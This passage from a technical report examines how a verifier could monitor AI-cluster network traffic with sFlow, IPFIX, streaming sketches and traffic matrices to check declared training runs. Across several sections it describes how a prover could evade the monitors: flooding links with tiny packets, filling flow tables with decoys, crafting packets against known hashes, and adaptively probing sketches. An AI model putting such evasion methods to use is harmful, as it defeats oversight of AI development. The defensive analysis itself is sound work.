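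2. When the counter reaches zero, the switch copies the start of the current packet, 128 bytes by default, and draws a new random number.
3. The agent adds the packet's original length, the ports where it entered and left the switch, the sampling rate, and a running count of all the packets that the switch could have sampled.
4. The agent packs several samples into one message and sends it to the collector. It may hold a sample for at most one second.
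5. Every 20 to 120 seconds, the agent also sends the counters of each port, which are exact totals of the bytes and packets that went in and out.
6. The collector sorts the samples by sender, receiver or any other header field, and scales them up.

Suppose 1 in 100,000 packets is sampled, and the collector finds 24 samples that went from one accelerator to another. It estimates that the first sent the second 2.4 million packets, or 9.8 GB if each carried 4,096 bytes of data.

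The port counters give the collector an exact total to compare with its estimates, but they can't replace the samples. InMon, the company that maintains sFlow, points out in its slides that counters leave out addresses and protocols, so they can show a spike in traffic but not its cause.

sFlow has some weaknesses that matter more between distrustful states than inside one company. Agents send their data unencrypted, and an attacker could send the collector fake samples. Phaal and Lavine suggest a separate, secured network for the measurements. They also allow an overloaded agent to double N in its rate of 1 in N, as often as necessary, and forbid it to go back to the old rate by itself. A prover could use this to make the monitoring coarser by flooding a link with tiny packets. The verifier would at least notice, because every sample states the current rate.

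### Why the choice has to be random

Taking exactly every 100,000th packet would be simpler, but it can produce badly wrong estimates when traffic is regular. If packets from two accelerators strictly alternate on a link, every 100,000th packet comes from the same accelerator, and the other seems to have sent nothing. Zseby, Molina and colleagues (2009) warn in *Sampling and Filtering Techniques for IP Packet Selection* that a fixed sampling pattern will probably bias the estimate whenever it resembles a pattern in the traffic. This bias is a particular risk for training traffic, which is more repetitive than most.

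According to Phaal and Lavine, even small random variations in the gap between samples are enough to prevent this, as long as every number in the chosen range can occur. A generator that produced only even numbers would fail in the example of the two accelerators. Their advice is meant for accidental patterns, but a prover who could predict the random numbers might send hidden traffic in the gaps, so a treaty monitor would need numbers the prover cannot predict.

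Zseby and colleagues also describe a way to pick the same packets at several taps. Each tap computes a hash of the parts of the packet that stay the same along its route, and selects the packet if the hash falls in an agreed range. The verifier can then follow individual packets through the fabric and see where they disappear. Someone who knows the hash function could craft packets whose hashes never fall in the range. To prevent that, the taps can mix a secret value into the hash.

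### How IPFIX works

IPFIX groups packets into flows by a flow key, the list of fields that have to match. The five fields in the traditional key are the source and destination IP addresses, the source and destination port numbers, and the protocol (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013, *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol*).

The device keeps a table of current flows, often called a cache. For each packet, it reads the key fields and looks for a matching entry. If it finds one, it adds 1 to that entry's packet count and the packet's length to its byte count. Otherwise it creates a new entry.

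The device turns an entry into a finished record when one of two timers expires. The inactive timer expires when a flow has been silent for a set time, and the active timer expires when a flow has lasted for a set time. After the active timer expires, the device immediately starts a new entry for the same flow, and the collector has to join the pieces, as Extreme Networks' *Flow Expiration Criteria* explains. Arista's manual *Sampled Flow Tracking* gives defaults of 15 seconds for the inactive timer and 300 seconds for the active timer.

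IPFIX lets the device define what its records contain. The device first sends a template that lists the field types and their lengths, then sends records with only the values, in the same order. An agreement could therefore specify a template with exactly the fields that both sides accept. Each message carries a sequence number that counts the records sent so far, so the collector can tell if some went missing.

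The main difference is that an sFlow switch sends samples for a collector to count, while an IPFIX device does the counting itself and sends the results. The IPFIX device may count every packet or only a sample, which determines how accurate its records are. On many Arista switches, the hardware takes samples and a program on the switch's processor builds the flow records from them, according to Hornsberger and Kamisetty. The default sampling rate is 1 in 1,048,576. These records have the same sampling error as sFlow, although their byte counts and start and end times make them look exact.

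### The sampling error

Suppose a flow has m packets and the switch picks each one with probability 1/N, independently of the others. The number of samples, c, then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in m tosses of a very lopsided coin. Its mean is m/N and its variance is

m × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N).

When N is large, the last factor is almost 1, so the variance is practically equal to the mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, or about √c. The collector multiplies c by N to estimate m, which enlarges the estimate and its error by the same factor. Relative to the estimate, the standard deviation is therefore √c/c = 1/√c. About 95% of results lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, so the error is, with 95% confidence, at most about

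196/√c percent.

The formula does not include the total amount of traffic. Phaal and Panchen note in *Packet Sampling Basics* that a link with a hundred times as many packets, sampled at a hundredth of the rate, gives the same accuracy. Halving the error requires four times as many samples.

A pair of accelerators that exchanges 10 GB in one training step sends 2.4 million packets. If the switch samples 1 in 100,000 packets, it takes about 24 samples in that step, and the error is ±40%. After 360 steps, which take 37 minutes at the 6.2 seconds per step estimated for Llama 3, there are about 8,800 samples and the error is ±2%. The table shows the expected number of samples and the error for three sampling rates, the last of which is Arista's default.

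| Traffic between one pair | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (10 GB) | 244 (±13%) | 24 (±40%) | 2 (no useful estimate) |
| 10 steps (100 GB) | 2,440 (±4%) | 244 (±13%) | 23 (±41%) |
| 360 steps (3.6 TB) | 87,900 (±0.7%) | 8,800 (±2%) | 838 (±7%) |

Google Cloud's published accuracy figures for its sampled flow logs follow the same pattern. For hosts near the bottom of its range, accuracy is 46% with 10,000 packets, 83% with 100,000 and 95% with a million. The error shrinks from 54% to 17% to 5%, roughly by a factor of √10 each time. Google bases these figures on the average sampling rates of its hosts, so they are not an independent test of the formula.

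The formula gives an upper limit, and the true error can be well below it when one flow dominates a link. In Phaal and Panchen's example, 1,000 of 2,500 samples from a million packets are voice traffic. The formula gives an error of ±6.2%, but the actual error is ±4.8%. The collector knows the exact number of packets on the link, so it only has to estimate what share of them were voice. That multiplies the error by the square root of one minus the share, in this case √0.6. AI fabrics have few flows, and one of them may well take up 90% of a link, which would reduce the ±40% error for a single step to about ±13%.

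Byte estimates can have an additional error because packets differ in size. This error is small here because nearly all the data packets in a large transfer are the same length, and the collector can use the operation code in the header to separate them from acknowledgements.

### How much data sFlow produces

At full speed, the reference cluster sends 196 billion packets per second. Sampling 1 in 100,000 packets gives about 2 million samples per second. Each sample takes 192 bytes in the sFlow format, including 128 bytes copied from the packet. Its share of the message headers brings the total to about 200 bytes, so the cluster produces 392 MB of samples per second, or 1.4 TB per hour.

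Over 67 days that adds up to 2.3 PB, which just fits into the 2.4 PB. At 10% load it is 0.23 PB, so the verifier could sample 1 in 10,000 packets and use the more accurate column of the table. Operators tend to sample less often than that on fast links. IPng's *VPP with sFlow* recommends between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 for 100 Gb/s links, and mentions a rule of thumb that sets N to the link speed in megabits per second. For a 400 Gb/s link, the rule gives 1 in 400,000, and a 10 GB exchange would yield six samples.

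A monitor that uses only headers doesn't need most of the 128 bytes. The headers of a typical RoCEv2 packet end at byte 54, which leaves 74 bytes of payload in every sample. Nokia switches copy at least 256 bytes by default, including about 200 bytes of payload. The length is adjustable, and Phaal and Lavine present it as the way to control how much content is exposed to a collector. Cutting the copy to 54 bytes would remove the payload and shrink the output by more than a third.

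### How much data flow records produce

The number of flow records depends on how many connections there are, and hardly at all on how much data they carry. An estimate for the reference cluster needs four assumptions:

- Each accelerator sends on 4 to 15 connections, as in Meta's jobs on 128 GPUs.
- Every connection is active in every minute and keeps the same addresses and port numbers.
- The acknowledgements that come back on each connection form a second flow.
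- Each flow passes only one tap, and the active timer is one minute.

This gives 131,000 to 492,000 records per minute. An IPv4 record from Arista's hardware flow tracking takes 124 bytes, of which 81 are padding, so the cluster would produce 16 to 61 MB per minute, or at most 3.7 GB an hour. A 67-day run would need less than 6 TB, a small fraction of the space that sFlow samples would need. If the device counts every packet, there is no sampling error.

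The second and fourth assumptions keep the number of records low, and either could fail. If the network spreads each connection over all 32 links that lead up from a rack, each tap makes its own record and the output rises to as much as 117 GB an hour, which would still fit. But a sender can also spread traffic by varying the UDP source port. With the traditional key, every new port number starts a new flow, so a monitor of such a network should leave the source port out of the key.

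Long transfers cause another problem because Arista's records have only four bytes for the byte count. The count can't go above 4.3 billion, which a connection using a whole 400 Gb/s port would exceed in 86 milliseconds. Unless the switch exports the record before then, the count restarts from zero and the total is wrong. The packet count also has four bytes but would take six minutes to overflow at the same speed, so the collector could work out the bytes from the packet count. IPFIX also allows eight-byte counters, which an agreement could require.

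### What gets blurred

Sampling is accurate for large flows over long periods but for little else. If 1 in N packets is sampled, the chance that a flow of m packets leaves no sample is about e^(−m/N). In the example with eight accelerators and a small model, each accelerator sends 448 MB per step, or 109,000 packets. At a sampling rate of 1 in 100,000, a third of these bursts would not be sampled. A flow would need about 300,000 packets, or 1.2 GB, to have a 95% chance of being sampled at least once. Sampling also usually misses rare events such as dropped packets, so newer versions of sFlow report drops separately.

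Sampling makes a flow's start time uncertain because the first sample arrives, on average, only after 100,000 packets. This takes 8 milliseconds on a port at full speed, but a connection that sends 1,000 packets a second could go unnoticed for more than a minute and a half.

Short bursts are hard to see on one port but easier to see across many. A port at full speed yields about 120 samples per second, so a 10-millisecond burst leaves one sample on average. If all 16,384 accelerators burst together, they leave almost 20,000 samples, which would be plenty to show a common rhythm. However, sFlow timestamps each message but not each sample, and a sample may wait up to a second before it is sent. A 6.2-second cycle would still be visible despite this delay, but a half-second cycle would not. A purpose-built tap could timestamp every sample precisely, as Arista's Postcard Telemetry, a different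 sampling feature, already does. The port counters can't show the rhythm because they are read only once every 20 seconds and so average over three whole steps.

Flow records lose timing detail even when the device counts every packet, because a record contains only the start, the end and the total. With Arista's default timers, a flow counts as inactive after 15 seconds without traffic. The pauses within a training step are much shorter than that, so one record would cover the full 300 seconds allowed for an active flow, or 48 steps of the Llama 3 run, and would not show the bursts within them.

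The verifier can recover some of this detail by shortening the active timer. With a one-second timer, the cluster would produce at most 60 times as many records as with a one-minute timer, or up to 353 TB over 67 days. That fits easily if each flow passes one tap, but if each flow is spread over 32 links, the total could reach 11 PB, which would not fit.

### How well the tools suit AI clusters in 2026

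sFlow needs no changes to cover RoCEv2, because the fields that a monitor wants are already in the 128 bytes that it copies. The collector only has to know how to read them. Phaal (2018) announced that sFlow-RT, a widely used collector, could decode the InfiniBand transport header in RoCEv2 packets. At NANOG 96, a meeting of network operators in February 2026, one talk dealt specifically with monitoring RoCEv2 using sFlow.

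IPFIX requires more work, since someone has to define a field before a device can export it. The standard has no fields for queue pairs or RDMA operation codes. In February 2026, Lin and Zhang, two engineers at the Chinese network equipment maker New H3C, proposed eight new fields: the operation code, the partition key, both queue pairs, the packet sequence number and three groups of flags. These would add 18 bytes to a record. Lin and Zhang warn that reading the fields may slow the device down, and suggest sampling or special hardware to help.

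Their proposal leaves some questions open. The sequence number changes with every packet, so including it in the flow key would make each packet a separate flow. If it is not in the key, the record has room for only one value, and the proposal does not specify whether that should be the first or the last. A verifier would need both to look for gaps. The proposal is a personal draft that the IETF has not endorsed. It was due to expire on 31 August 2026, and there seems to be no second version.

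Manufacturers have gone ahead without a standard. Hornsberger (2026) announced in April that Arista's sampled flow tracking could recognize RoCEv2 and export the results over IPFIX. The feature works only while sFlow is off, so a verifier who relied on the prover's Arista switches would have to choose between sFlow and sampled flow tracking.

Juniper's *DC Flow Analyzer* comes closer to what a verifier needs because it counts each flow's packets and bytes in the switch hardware, without sampling, and includes the RoCEv2 queue pair in the flow key. It misses the first packets of every flow because the switch assigns a counter only after detecting the flow, but this hardly affects the totals for a transfer of several gigabytes.

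The table in the switch is a tighter limit. Juniper's holds 8,000 flows, and Arista's hardware version holds about 32,000. A rack switch in the reference cluster serves 16 accelerators. If each accelerator has 15 outgoing and 15 incoming connections, the switch would carry fewer than 1,000 flows, including acknowledgements, so either table is large enough in normal use. But Juniper's flow key includes the UDP source port, and the operator cannot change that key. If senders used a hundred port numbers for every connection, the same rack would produce almost 100,000 flows.

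Once the table is full, the switch ignores new flows, and Juniper warns that busy ports can leave no entries for other ports. A prover could fill the table on purpose by opening thousands of worthless connections before starting the one that matters. Zseby and colleagues describe a partial remedy called sample and hold. The device counts every packet of a flow that is already in the table, but each packet of a new flow has only a small chance of creating an entry, so large flows soon get entries and most small flows never do. A prover could still fill the table with enough medium-sized flows.

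## How does a streaming sketch count traffic in a small fixed memory?

A flow table that counts every packet is exact until it is full, but its size is limited because it has to sit in fast memory. With 4,096-byte payloads, the 16 accelerators of one rack in the reference cluster can send a packet every 5 nanoseconds, and the monitor has to find and update a counter in that time. On-chip memory (SRAM) is fast enough but small. Ordinary computer memory (DRAM) is large, but a single access takes tens of nanoseconds. In *New Directions in Traffic Measurement and Accounting*, Estan and Varghese wrote that, for internet links, a counter for every flow is too expensive in SRAM and too slow in DRAM. *Distributed Recoverable Sketches (Extended Version)* (2025) still names line speed and the shortage of SRAM as the two obstacles.

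A sketch is a fixed-size table of counters that many flows share. The monitor updates the table with each packet, and a verifier can later use it to estimate any flow's traffic with a known error. Each summary covers a set period, called a window, after which the monitor exports the table and resets its counters to zero.

A monitor cannot avoid some error if its memory doesn't grow with the number of flows. Cormode and Hadjieleftheriou (2009) explain why in *Finding the Frequent Items in Streams of Data*. Suppose N different flows send one packet each, and then a single flow sends N − 1 packets. That flow accounts for more than half of all the packets only if it was among the original N. To always answer correctly, a monitor would have to remember all N flows.

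### The Count-Min sketch

*An Improved Data Stream Summary* (Cormode and Muthukrishnan, 2003) introduced the Count-Min sketch, which has d rows of w counters, all starting at zero. Each row has its own hash function, which turns a flow's identifier (here, the addresses of the sender and receiver) into a column number from 1 to w. A flow always gets the same column within a given row, but its column usually differs from row to row.

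- **Update.** When a packet arrives, the monitor computes the flow's column in each row and adds the packet's length to those d counters.
- **Query.** To estimate a flow's traffic, the verifier looks up the same d counters and takes the smallest.

The estimate is never too low. The monitor adds every byte of the flow to all d of its counters and never subtracts, so each counter holds at least the flow's true total. Other flows that share a counter can only make it larger. The smallest of the d counters has the least extra traffic in it.

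Suppose a sketch has three rows and four columns, and five flows send 100 GB in all: A sends 50 GB, B 30, C 10, D 6 and E 4. The letters in brackets show which flows share each counter, but the monitor stores only the numbers.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 60 (A, C) | 34 (B, E) | 6 (D) | 0 |
| Row 2 | 6 (D) | 0 | 80 (A, B) | 14 (C, E) |
| Row 3 | 4 (E) | 56 (A, D) | 0 | 40 (B, C) |

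The three counters for A hold 60, 80 and 56, so the estimate is 56 GB, which is 6 GB too high. The estimates for B and C are 34 and 14 GB, each 4 GB too high. D and E each have a counter to themselves in at least one row, so their estimates are exact.

The sketch also returns an estimate for flows that never existed. If a sixth flow, F, had columns 1, 4 and 2, its counters would hold 60, 14 and 56. The verifier would estimate that F sent 14 GB, although it sent nothing.

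### How large the overcount can be

Cormode and Muthukrishnan's guarantee has two parameters. The first, ε, is the largest acceptable overcount as a share of total traffic. The second, δ, is the probability of exceeding it. They set

w = e/ε and d = ln(1/δ),

rounded up, where e is 2.718, the base of natural logarithms. If the total traffic is T, the estimate for any one flow is then at most εT too high, with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof has three steps.

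1. In a given row, any other flow lands on the same counter with probability of at most 1/w, which is ε/e. The expected overcount in that row is therefore at most (ε/e) × T.
2. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative reaches e times its average with a probability of at most 1/e. The overcount in one row therefore exceeds εT with a probability of at most 1/e.
3. The estimate is off by more than εT only if this happens in every row. The rows use independent hash functions, so the probability is at most (1/e)^d, which is δ.

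The first step needs only a weak form of randomness called pairwise independence, which applies to each pair of flows. A function with this property requires storing two numbers and doing a little arithmetic, so it suits hardware.

Halving ε doubles the number of counters a sketch needs, whereas sampling would need four times as much memory. Estan and Varghese found that their own methods had the same advantage over sampling.

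The guarantee covers one flow at a time, so a verifier who wants every estimate to be within the limit has to divide δ by the number of flows. With 164,000 flows, 17 rows are enough for 99% confidence that every estimate is within the limit, because each extra row makes a failure about 2.7 times less likely.

### Listing the heavy hitters

A verifier can use a Count-Min sketch to estimate a given flow's traffic, but cannot get a list of flows from it because it stores no identifiers. The verifier often wants a list of the heavy hitters, which are flows that account for more than a chosen share of all traffic. Cormode and Muthukrishnan add a second, short table for them. After each packet, the monitor looks up the flow's new estimate and adds the flow to this table if the estimate exceeds the threshold. If the threshold is 1% of all traffic, at most 100 flows can have actual traffic above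 it.

An older family of methods stores identifiers from the start and needs no hash table of shared counters. Misra and Gries published the first version for many items in 1982, and two other groups rediscovered it twenty years later, according to Cormode and Hadjieleftheriou. The monitor keeps a list of at most k flows, each with a count. For each packet, it does one of three things:

- If the flow is on the list, it adds 1 to the count.
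- If the flow is not on the list and there is room, it adds the flow with a count of 1.
- If the list is full, it subtracts 1 from every count and removes the flows that reach zero.

Misra-Gries can undercount a flow but never overcounts it. Each subtraction cancels k + 1 packets, one from each of the k flows on the list plus the packet that has just arrived. Among n packets there can be at most n/(k + 1) subtractions, so no flow's count is too low by more than that.

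*Efficient Computation of Frequent and Top-k Elements in Data Streams*, by Metwally, Agrawal and El Abbadi, describes Space-Saving, which changes only the third rule. When the list is full, an unlisted flow replaces the flow with the smallest count and starts at that count plus 1. The monitor also records the replaced flow's count, which is the most by which the new entry can be too high.

In one example, a list with two places receives packets from X, Y, Y and Z. After three packets, the list has X at 1 and Y at 2. Z then replaces X and gets a count of 2, of which 1 is inherited from X, so the verifier can tell that Z sent either one or two packets.

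Every packet raises the list's total count by exactly 1, so after n packets the m entries sum to n, and the smallest can't exceed n/m. This limits the overcount of every entry and means that any flow with more than n/m packets must be on the list. Agarwal, Cormode and colleagues proved in *Mergeable Summaries* that each of the two methods can be converted into the other.

A Space-Saving monitor counts bytes by adding each packet's length to a counter instead of adding 1. This is harder with Misra-Gries, because a long packet might have to cancel many short ones. *A High-Performance Algorithm for Identifying Frequent Items in Data Streams* (2017) gives a version of Misra-Gries that does a constant amount of work per packet on average.

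Space-Saving would also stop a prover from hiding large flows by filling the flow table with decoy connections. Suppose the table for one rack has 8,000 entries, like Juniper's. At 10% load, the rack sends 4.8 TB a minute, so any flow of more than 0.6 GB in that minute is certain to be in the table, however many decoys came first. The prover can raise this threshold only by sending more traffic, and the threshold is at most 6 GB, when all 16 ports run at full speed.

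### Count Sketch and a comparison

*Finding Frequent Items in Data Streams* (Charikar, Chen and Farach-Colton) described Count Sketch shortly before Count-Min appeared. Count Sketch uses the same kind of table, but a second hash function in each row gives every flow a plus or minus sign. The monitor adds each packet's length to the flow's counter if the sign is plus and subtracts it if the sign is minus. To query a flow, the verifier multiplies each of its counters by the flow's sign in that row and takes the median of the results. In the example above, A and C share a counter in row 1. That row's estimate for A would be 60 GB if their signs agree and 40 GB if they differ, and the average of the two is the true 50 GB. Errors from many small flows therefore tend to cancel out. The typical error in one row is the square root of S/w, where S is the sum of the squares of the other flows' totals.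 Unlike Count-Min, Count Sketch can produce estimates that are too low.

The next table compares the methods for ε = 0.00001, or 0.001% of total traffic. The figures are for five rows of counters in each of the two sketches, eight-byte counters, and eight bytes per pair of IPv4 addresses. Count Sketch has a different kind of error bound, so its figures are for a counter array the same size as the other sketch's.

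| Method | Memory | Error | Lists large flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count-Min | 11 MB | At most 0.001% of the total too high, with 99.3% probability | No |
| Count Sketch | 11 MB | Too high or too low, depending on the squares of the flows | No |
| Misra-Gries | 1.6 MB | At most 0.001% of the total too low, always | Yes |
| Space-Saving | 2.4 MB | At most 0.001% of the total too high, always | Yes |

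The lists need much less memory for the same guarantee. Metwally and colleagues calculated that, for ten million possible items and an error of 1%, Space-Saving needed 100 counters, while multistage filters, a method by Estan and Varghese that resembles Count-Min, needed 4,155. *Space-optimal Heavy Hitters with Strong Error Bounds*, by Berinde, Cormode and colleagues, proves a stronger guarantee for the lists. Their error depends only on the traffic outside the largest flows, and it is zero if there are no more flows than entries.

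All four can be merged, which matters when there are many taps and each captures only part of the traffic. Two Count-Min tables, or two Count Sketch tables, can be added cell by cell if they use the same hash functions. Agarwal and colleagues found a way to merge two of the lists without increasing the size or the error bound.

### Why the general bound is weak for AI traffic

These methods work best when a few flows dominate. Cormode and Muthukrishnan, in *Summarizing and Mining Skewed Data Streams*, found such skew in internet traffic, phone calls and text. They model it with a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th largest flow is proportional to 1/i^z, and show that a Count-Min sketch needs fewer counters when z is greater than 1, but not when traffic is flatter. They also prove that any summary with the same guarantee for all kinds of traffic needs memory on the order of 1/ε, where ε is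 the allowed error as a fraction of total traffic, so a better sketch design would save little memory.

Training traffic is spread fairly evenly over many pairs of accelerators. If each accelerator in the reference cluster sends equal amounts to 10 others, there are 163,840 pairs, each with 0.0006% of the total. At 10% load, a pair sends 30 GB a minute and the whole cluster sends 4.9 PB. For the 11 MB Count-Min sketch in the table, the guaranteed limit on the overcount is 0.001% of the total, or 49 GB, which is more than the pair's own traffic. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1% of a pair's traffic would take 1.8 GB of memory.

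In practice, the sketch would do far better than its guarantee because there are so few pairs. Each row has 271,829 counters. The chance that none of the other 163,839 pairs lands on a given pair's counter is

(1 − 1/271,829)^163,839 ≈ 55%.

A pair gets a wrong estimate only if it shares its counter in all five rows, which has a probability of 0.45⁵, or 1.9%. The sketch would therefore count about 98% of the pairs exactly. Of the roughly 3,100 others, nearly all would share a counter with just one other pair in their best row, so the estimate would be twice the true figure. (Count Sketch would do worse here. With the same table, it would get about 85% of the pairs exactly right, because a median needs more good rows than a minimum does.)

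But this result helps only a verifier who already knows which pairs to ask about. The cluster has 268 million possible sender-receiver pairs. If the verifier asked about all of them, 1.9% of the pairs with no traffic would appear to have some. That is 5.1 million false positives, or 31 for every pair with real traffic. Eliminating almost all of them would take a sketch of about 25 rows and 54 MB.

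### When an exact table is enough

A list of the real pairs would rule out the phantoms, but adding an eight-byte total to each pair would make that list an exact table. For 163,840 pairs, the table takes 2.6 MB, a quarter of the sketch's memory, and every count is correct.

The case for exact tables is even stronger at a single tap. The 16 accelerators in one rack have only 160 outgoing pairs, which fit in 2.6 KB. The monitor could also reserve a counter for every possible sender-receiver pair, which takes 2.1 MB with 16 senders, 16,384 receivers and eight bytes per counter. This table needs no hashing, and a prover can't overfill it, because every pair already has a counter. The monitor can count packets with any other address in one extra counter, which should stay at zero.

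The counts don't need to be perfectly accurate for a verifier to compare them with a calculation of the declared traffic. Avesani and colleagues point out that headers make the bytes on the network exceed the training data by up to a few percent, and retransmissions add more. But unlike this overhead, a sketch's errors leave the counts for most pairs exact and make a few pairs appear to send twice as much as they do.

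Mixture-of-experts models require more entries in an exact table because each accelerator may send to every other one in its group. *Communication-Semantic-Aware RDMA Loss Recovery for QP-scalable Hyperscale AI Training* (2026) uses this all-to-all pattern as its typical training load. With groups of 256, a rack has up to 4,080 outgoing pairs, which still need only 65 kilobytes at 16 bytes each.

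The number of entries grows faster if the monitor counts each connection separately. NVIDIA's communication library uses several queue pairs for each message, according to *Congestion-Aware Path Selection for Load Balancing in AI Clusters* (2025). With eight queue pairs for every pair of accelerators, the rack would have about 32,600 flows, slightly more than Arista's hardware table can hold. For most of the verifier's questions, leaving the queue pair out of the key, as with the UDP source port, is simpler than using a sketch.

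An exact table could also become too large at a device that monitors traffic from the whole cluster. In groups of 256, the 16,384 accelerators form 4.2 million pairs, which would take 67 MB. The 11 MB sketch would use less memory, but about 15 pairs would share each counter, and a typical estimate would be twelve times too high. Count Sketch would be more accurate, with estimates typically too high or too low by about twice a pair's traffic. Neither sketch could measure an ordinary pair, but both would reveal one that sent a hundred times the average.

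The most promising use of a sketch here may be to count undeclared traffic. If the prover has to declare which accelerators exchange data, the monitor can keep exact counters for those pairs and put all other traffic into a small sketch. The sketch's error bound then scales with the undeclared traffic alone. If that is 0.1% of the total, the bound is a thousand times smaller than if the same sketch counted all traffic, and an undeclared pair with substantial traffic would stand out.

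### Speed and accuracy in hardware

Recent hardware is fast enough for both sketches and tables. *A streaming algorithm and hardware accelerator for top-K flow detection* (Gallardo-Pavesi, Fernández and colleagues, 2025) describes a sketch built on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. The sketch runs at 392 MHz and processes one packet per clock cycle. That is fast enough for a link of more than 200 Gb/s carrying 64-byte packets, the smallest Ethernet allows, or 1,300 Gb/s carrying 435-byte packets, the smallest average packet size in the paper's test data.

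AI clusters send larger packets, so the same circuit could handle more traffic. At full speed with 4,096-byte payloads, a rack's 16 ports together send 191 million packets per second, about half of what the circuit can process. With 1,024-byte payloads they send 724 million, and the monitor would need two circuits. The sketch and its list of large flows take up 6.25% of the chip's memory blocks of the largest type, while the 2.1 MB exact table for a rack would take up about 7%.

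Gallardo-Pavesi and colleagues tested the methods' accuracy on nine one-minute recordings of internet traffic, each containing 395,000 to 7.3 million flows. The next table shows the average error for the largest flows when each method has about 1.5 MB of memory. The tested version of Count-Min uses conservative update, which reduces overcounting by raising only the smallest of a flow's counters.

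| Flows measured | Count-Min, conservative update | Count Sketch | Their sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest 1,024 | 0.11% | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| Largest 8,192 | 1.01% | 0.98% | 0.11% |
| Largest 32,768 | 15.86% | 35.19% | 1.22% |

The figures assume a perfect list of the largest flows. The faster, approximate list built in hardware correctly identified 95% to 96% of those flows, with an average error of about 1%.

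The new sketch is accurate because internet traffic is skewed, and it would lose much of its advantage on an AI fabric. Three of its six rows use eight-bit counters, which are small, so more of them fit in memory. They are useful for the many flows with only a handful of packets, but they overflow after 254 packets, and the algorithm then ignores them. A port at full speed sends that many in 21 microseconds. At that speed, the two rows of 16-bit counters overflow after 5.5 milliseconds, leaving only one row of 65,536 counters. That row would still be plenty for the 160 pairs of one rack.

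Programmable switches are faster than FPGAs but allow fewer kinds of operations. *Cardinality is Not Enough* (2026) describes SegSketch, a sketch that estimates how many different partners each machine contacts. With 32 kilobytes of memory, it reached 28 million packets per second, a little more than two full 400 Gb/s ports would send. A version for a Tofino switch chip does some of the work on the switch's ordinary processor, because the chip can't efficiently maintain a sorted structure such as a heap. *immUNITY* (2026), a system for detecting slow attacks, puts its sketch in the last part of the switch's pipeline, because a sketch next to its main flow table could use up the available memory and processing stages.

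Kfoury, Mazloum and colleagues (*Real-Time Flow Measurements and Telemetry Collection*, 2025) tested an arrangement close to what a treaty monitor would need. An optical tap copies all packets to a Tofino switch, which tracks flows with a Count-Min sketch and writes its reports directly into a collector's memory by RDMA. The system can write about 20 million reports per second. But the internet traffic in their accuracy test averaged only 3 Gb/s, less than 1% of the capacity of one port in the reference cluster.

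Software alone is a poor substitute for a special switch. *PSketch* (2025) runs inside the Linux kernel and is designed with machine-learning traffic in mind, but it was tested with 10 Gb/s recordings. On the servers of an AI cluster, it would also miss most of the relevant traffic, because RDMA bypasses the operating system.

### When the prover chooses the traffic

The bounds for Count-Min and Count Sketch assume that the traffic does not depend on the hash functions. Ordinary network users have no reason to violate this assumption, but a prover might. A prover who knows the hash functions can work out which flows share counters and send decoy traffic on those flows.

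With Count-Min, decoy traffic can only raise estimates, so a prover could not hide a large transfer but could make many harmless pairs look just as busy. Count Sketch is more vulnerable because decoys with the opposite sign can cancel a real flow's traffic in the estimate and hide it.

Keeping the hash functions secret helps only as long as the prover can't learn about them from the results. If the prover sees the estimates during the run, it can send test traffic, observe which estimates rise, and choose its next traffic accordingly. Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms*, study data that an adversary adapts to the algorithm's earlier answers, and point out that most classical randomized methods lose their guarantees in this setting, while deterministic ones keep them. The bounds for Misra-Gries and Space-Saving, which are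 deterministic, therefore hold whatever the prover sends, as do the counts in an exact table with a place for every pair.

For problems that need randomness, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues give general ways to make an algorithm robust, usually with a moderate increase in memory. *Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy* (2020) instead adds noise to the answers so that they reveal little about the algorithm's random choices. The theory is still developing. *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (November 2026) treats the problem as a game between an algorithm with limited memory and an adversary with unlimited computing power.

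A simpler precaution is to withhold all estimates until the window ends, then draw new hash functions for the next one. The prover can't use what it learns from one window in the next, but the verifier can no longer add sketches from different windows cell by cell.

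## How are summaries from many taps combined into a traffic matrix?

The reference cluster has 32,768 links from rack switches to cluster switches, and a tap on one of them captures only a small part of what any accelerator sends. The verifier has to combine the summaries from all the taps to find out which accelerators work together. The usual result is a traffic matrix, a table with one row for each sender and one column for each receiver. The cell in row i and column j holds the number of bytes that i sent to j in one window.

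Suppose eight accelerators train four copies of the small model with 128 million weights, and each copy is split into two halves. Accelerators 1 to 4 hold the first half of the layers and 5 to 8 hold the second. In each step, every copy processes one batch of 32 text sequences, so about 50 MB of activations goes from the first half to the second and 50 MB of gradients comes back. Accelerators with the same half then sum their weight gradients in a ring of four. Each half has 128 MB of these gradients, so each accelerator sends 2 × 3/4 × 128 = 192 MB to its neighbor. The matrix for one step, in megabytes, looks like this:

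| From \ To | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 192 | | | 50 | | | |
| 2 | | | 192 | | | 50 | | |
| 3 | | | | 192 | | | 50 | |
| 4 | 192 | | | | | | | 50 |
| 5 | 50 | | | | | 192 | | |
| 6 | | 50 | | | | | 192 | |
| 7 | | | 50 | | | | | 192 |
| 8 | | | | 50 | 192 | | | |

Only 16 of the 64 cells contain anything. (Acknowledgements would add a small number in the opposite direction for each ring transfer, but a monitor that can read operation codes can leave them out.)

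*Analyzing 10 Petabit/s Network Data with Accelerated Associative (Token) Arrays* (Kepner, Jananthan and colleagues, 2026) lists quantities that an analyst can compute from a traffic matrix. The sum of a row is the total data one accelerator sent, 242 MB in this example. The number of filled cells in the row is the accelerator's fan-out, or how many partners it sent to, which is two in this example. Fan-in is the same count for a column. None of these quantities depends on the order of the rows and columns, so they stay the same if the taps replace every address with a random label, as long as all taps use the same label for each address.

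Matrices from successive windows can be added cell by cell, so sixty one-minute matrices sum to one matrix for the hour. Kepner and colleagues end each window after a fixed number of packets, which makes statistics on irregular internet traffic more stable. Windows of fixed duration suit a cluster better, because all taps can start and stop together and the verifier retains information about when traffic occurred.

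### How large the matrix is

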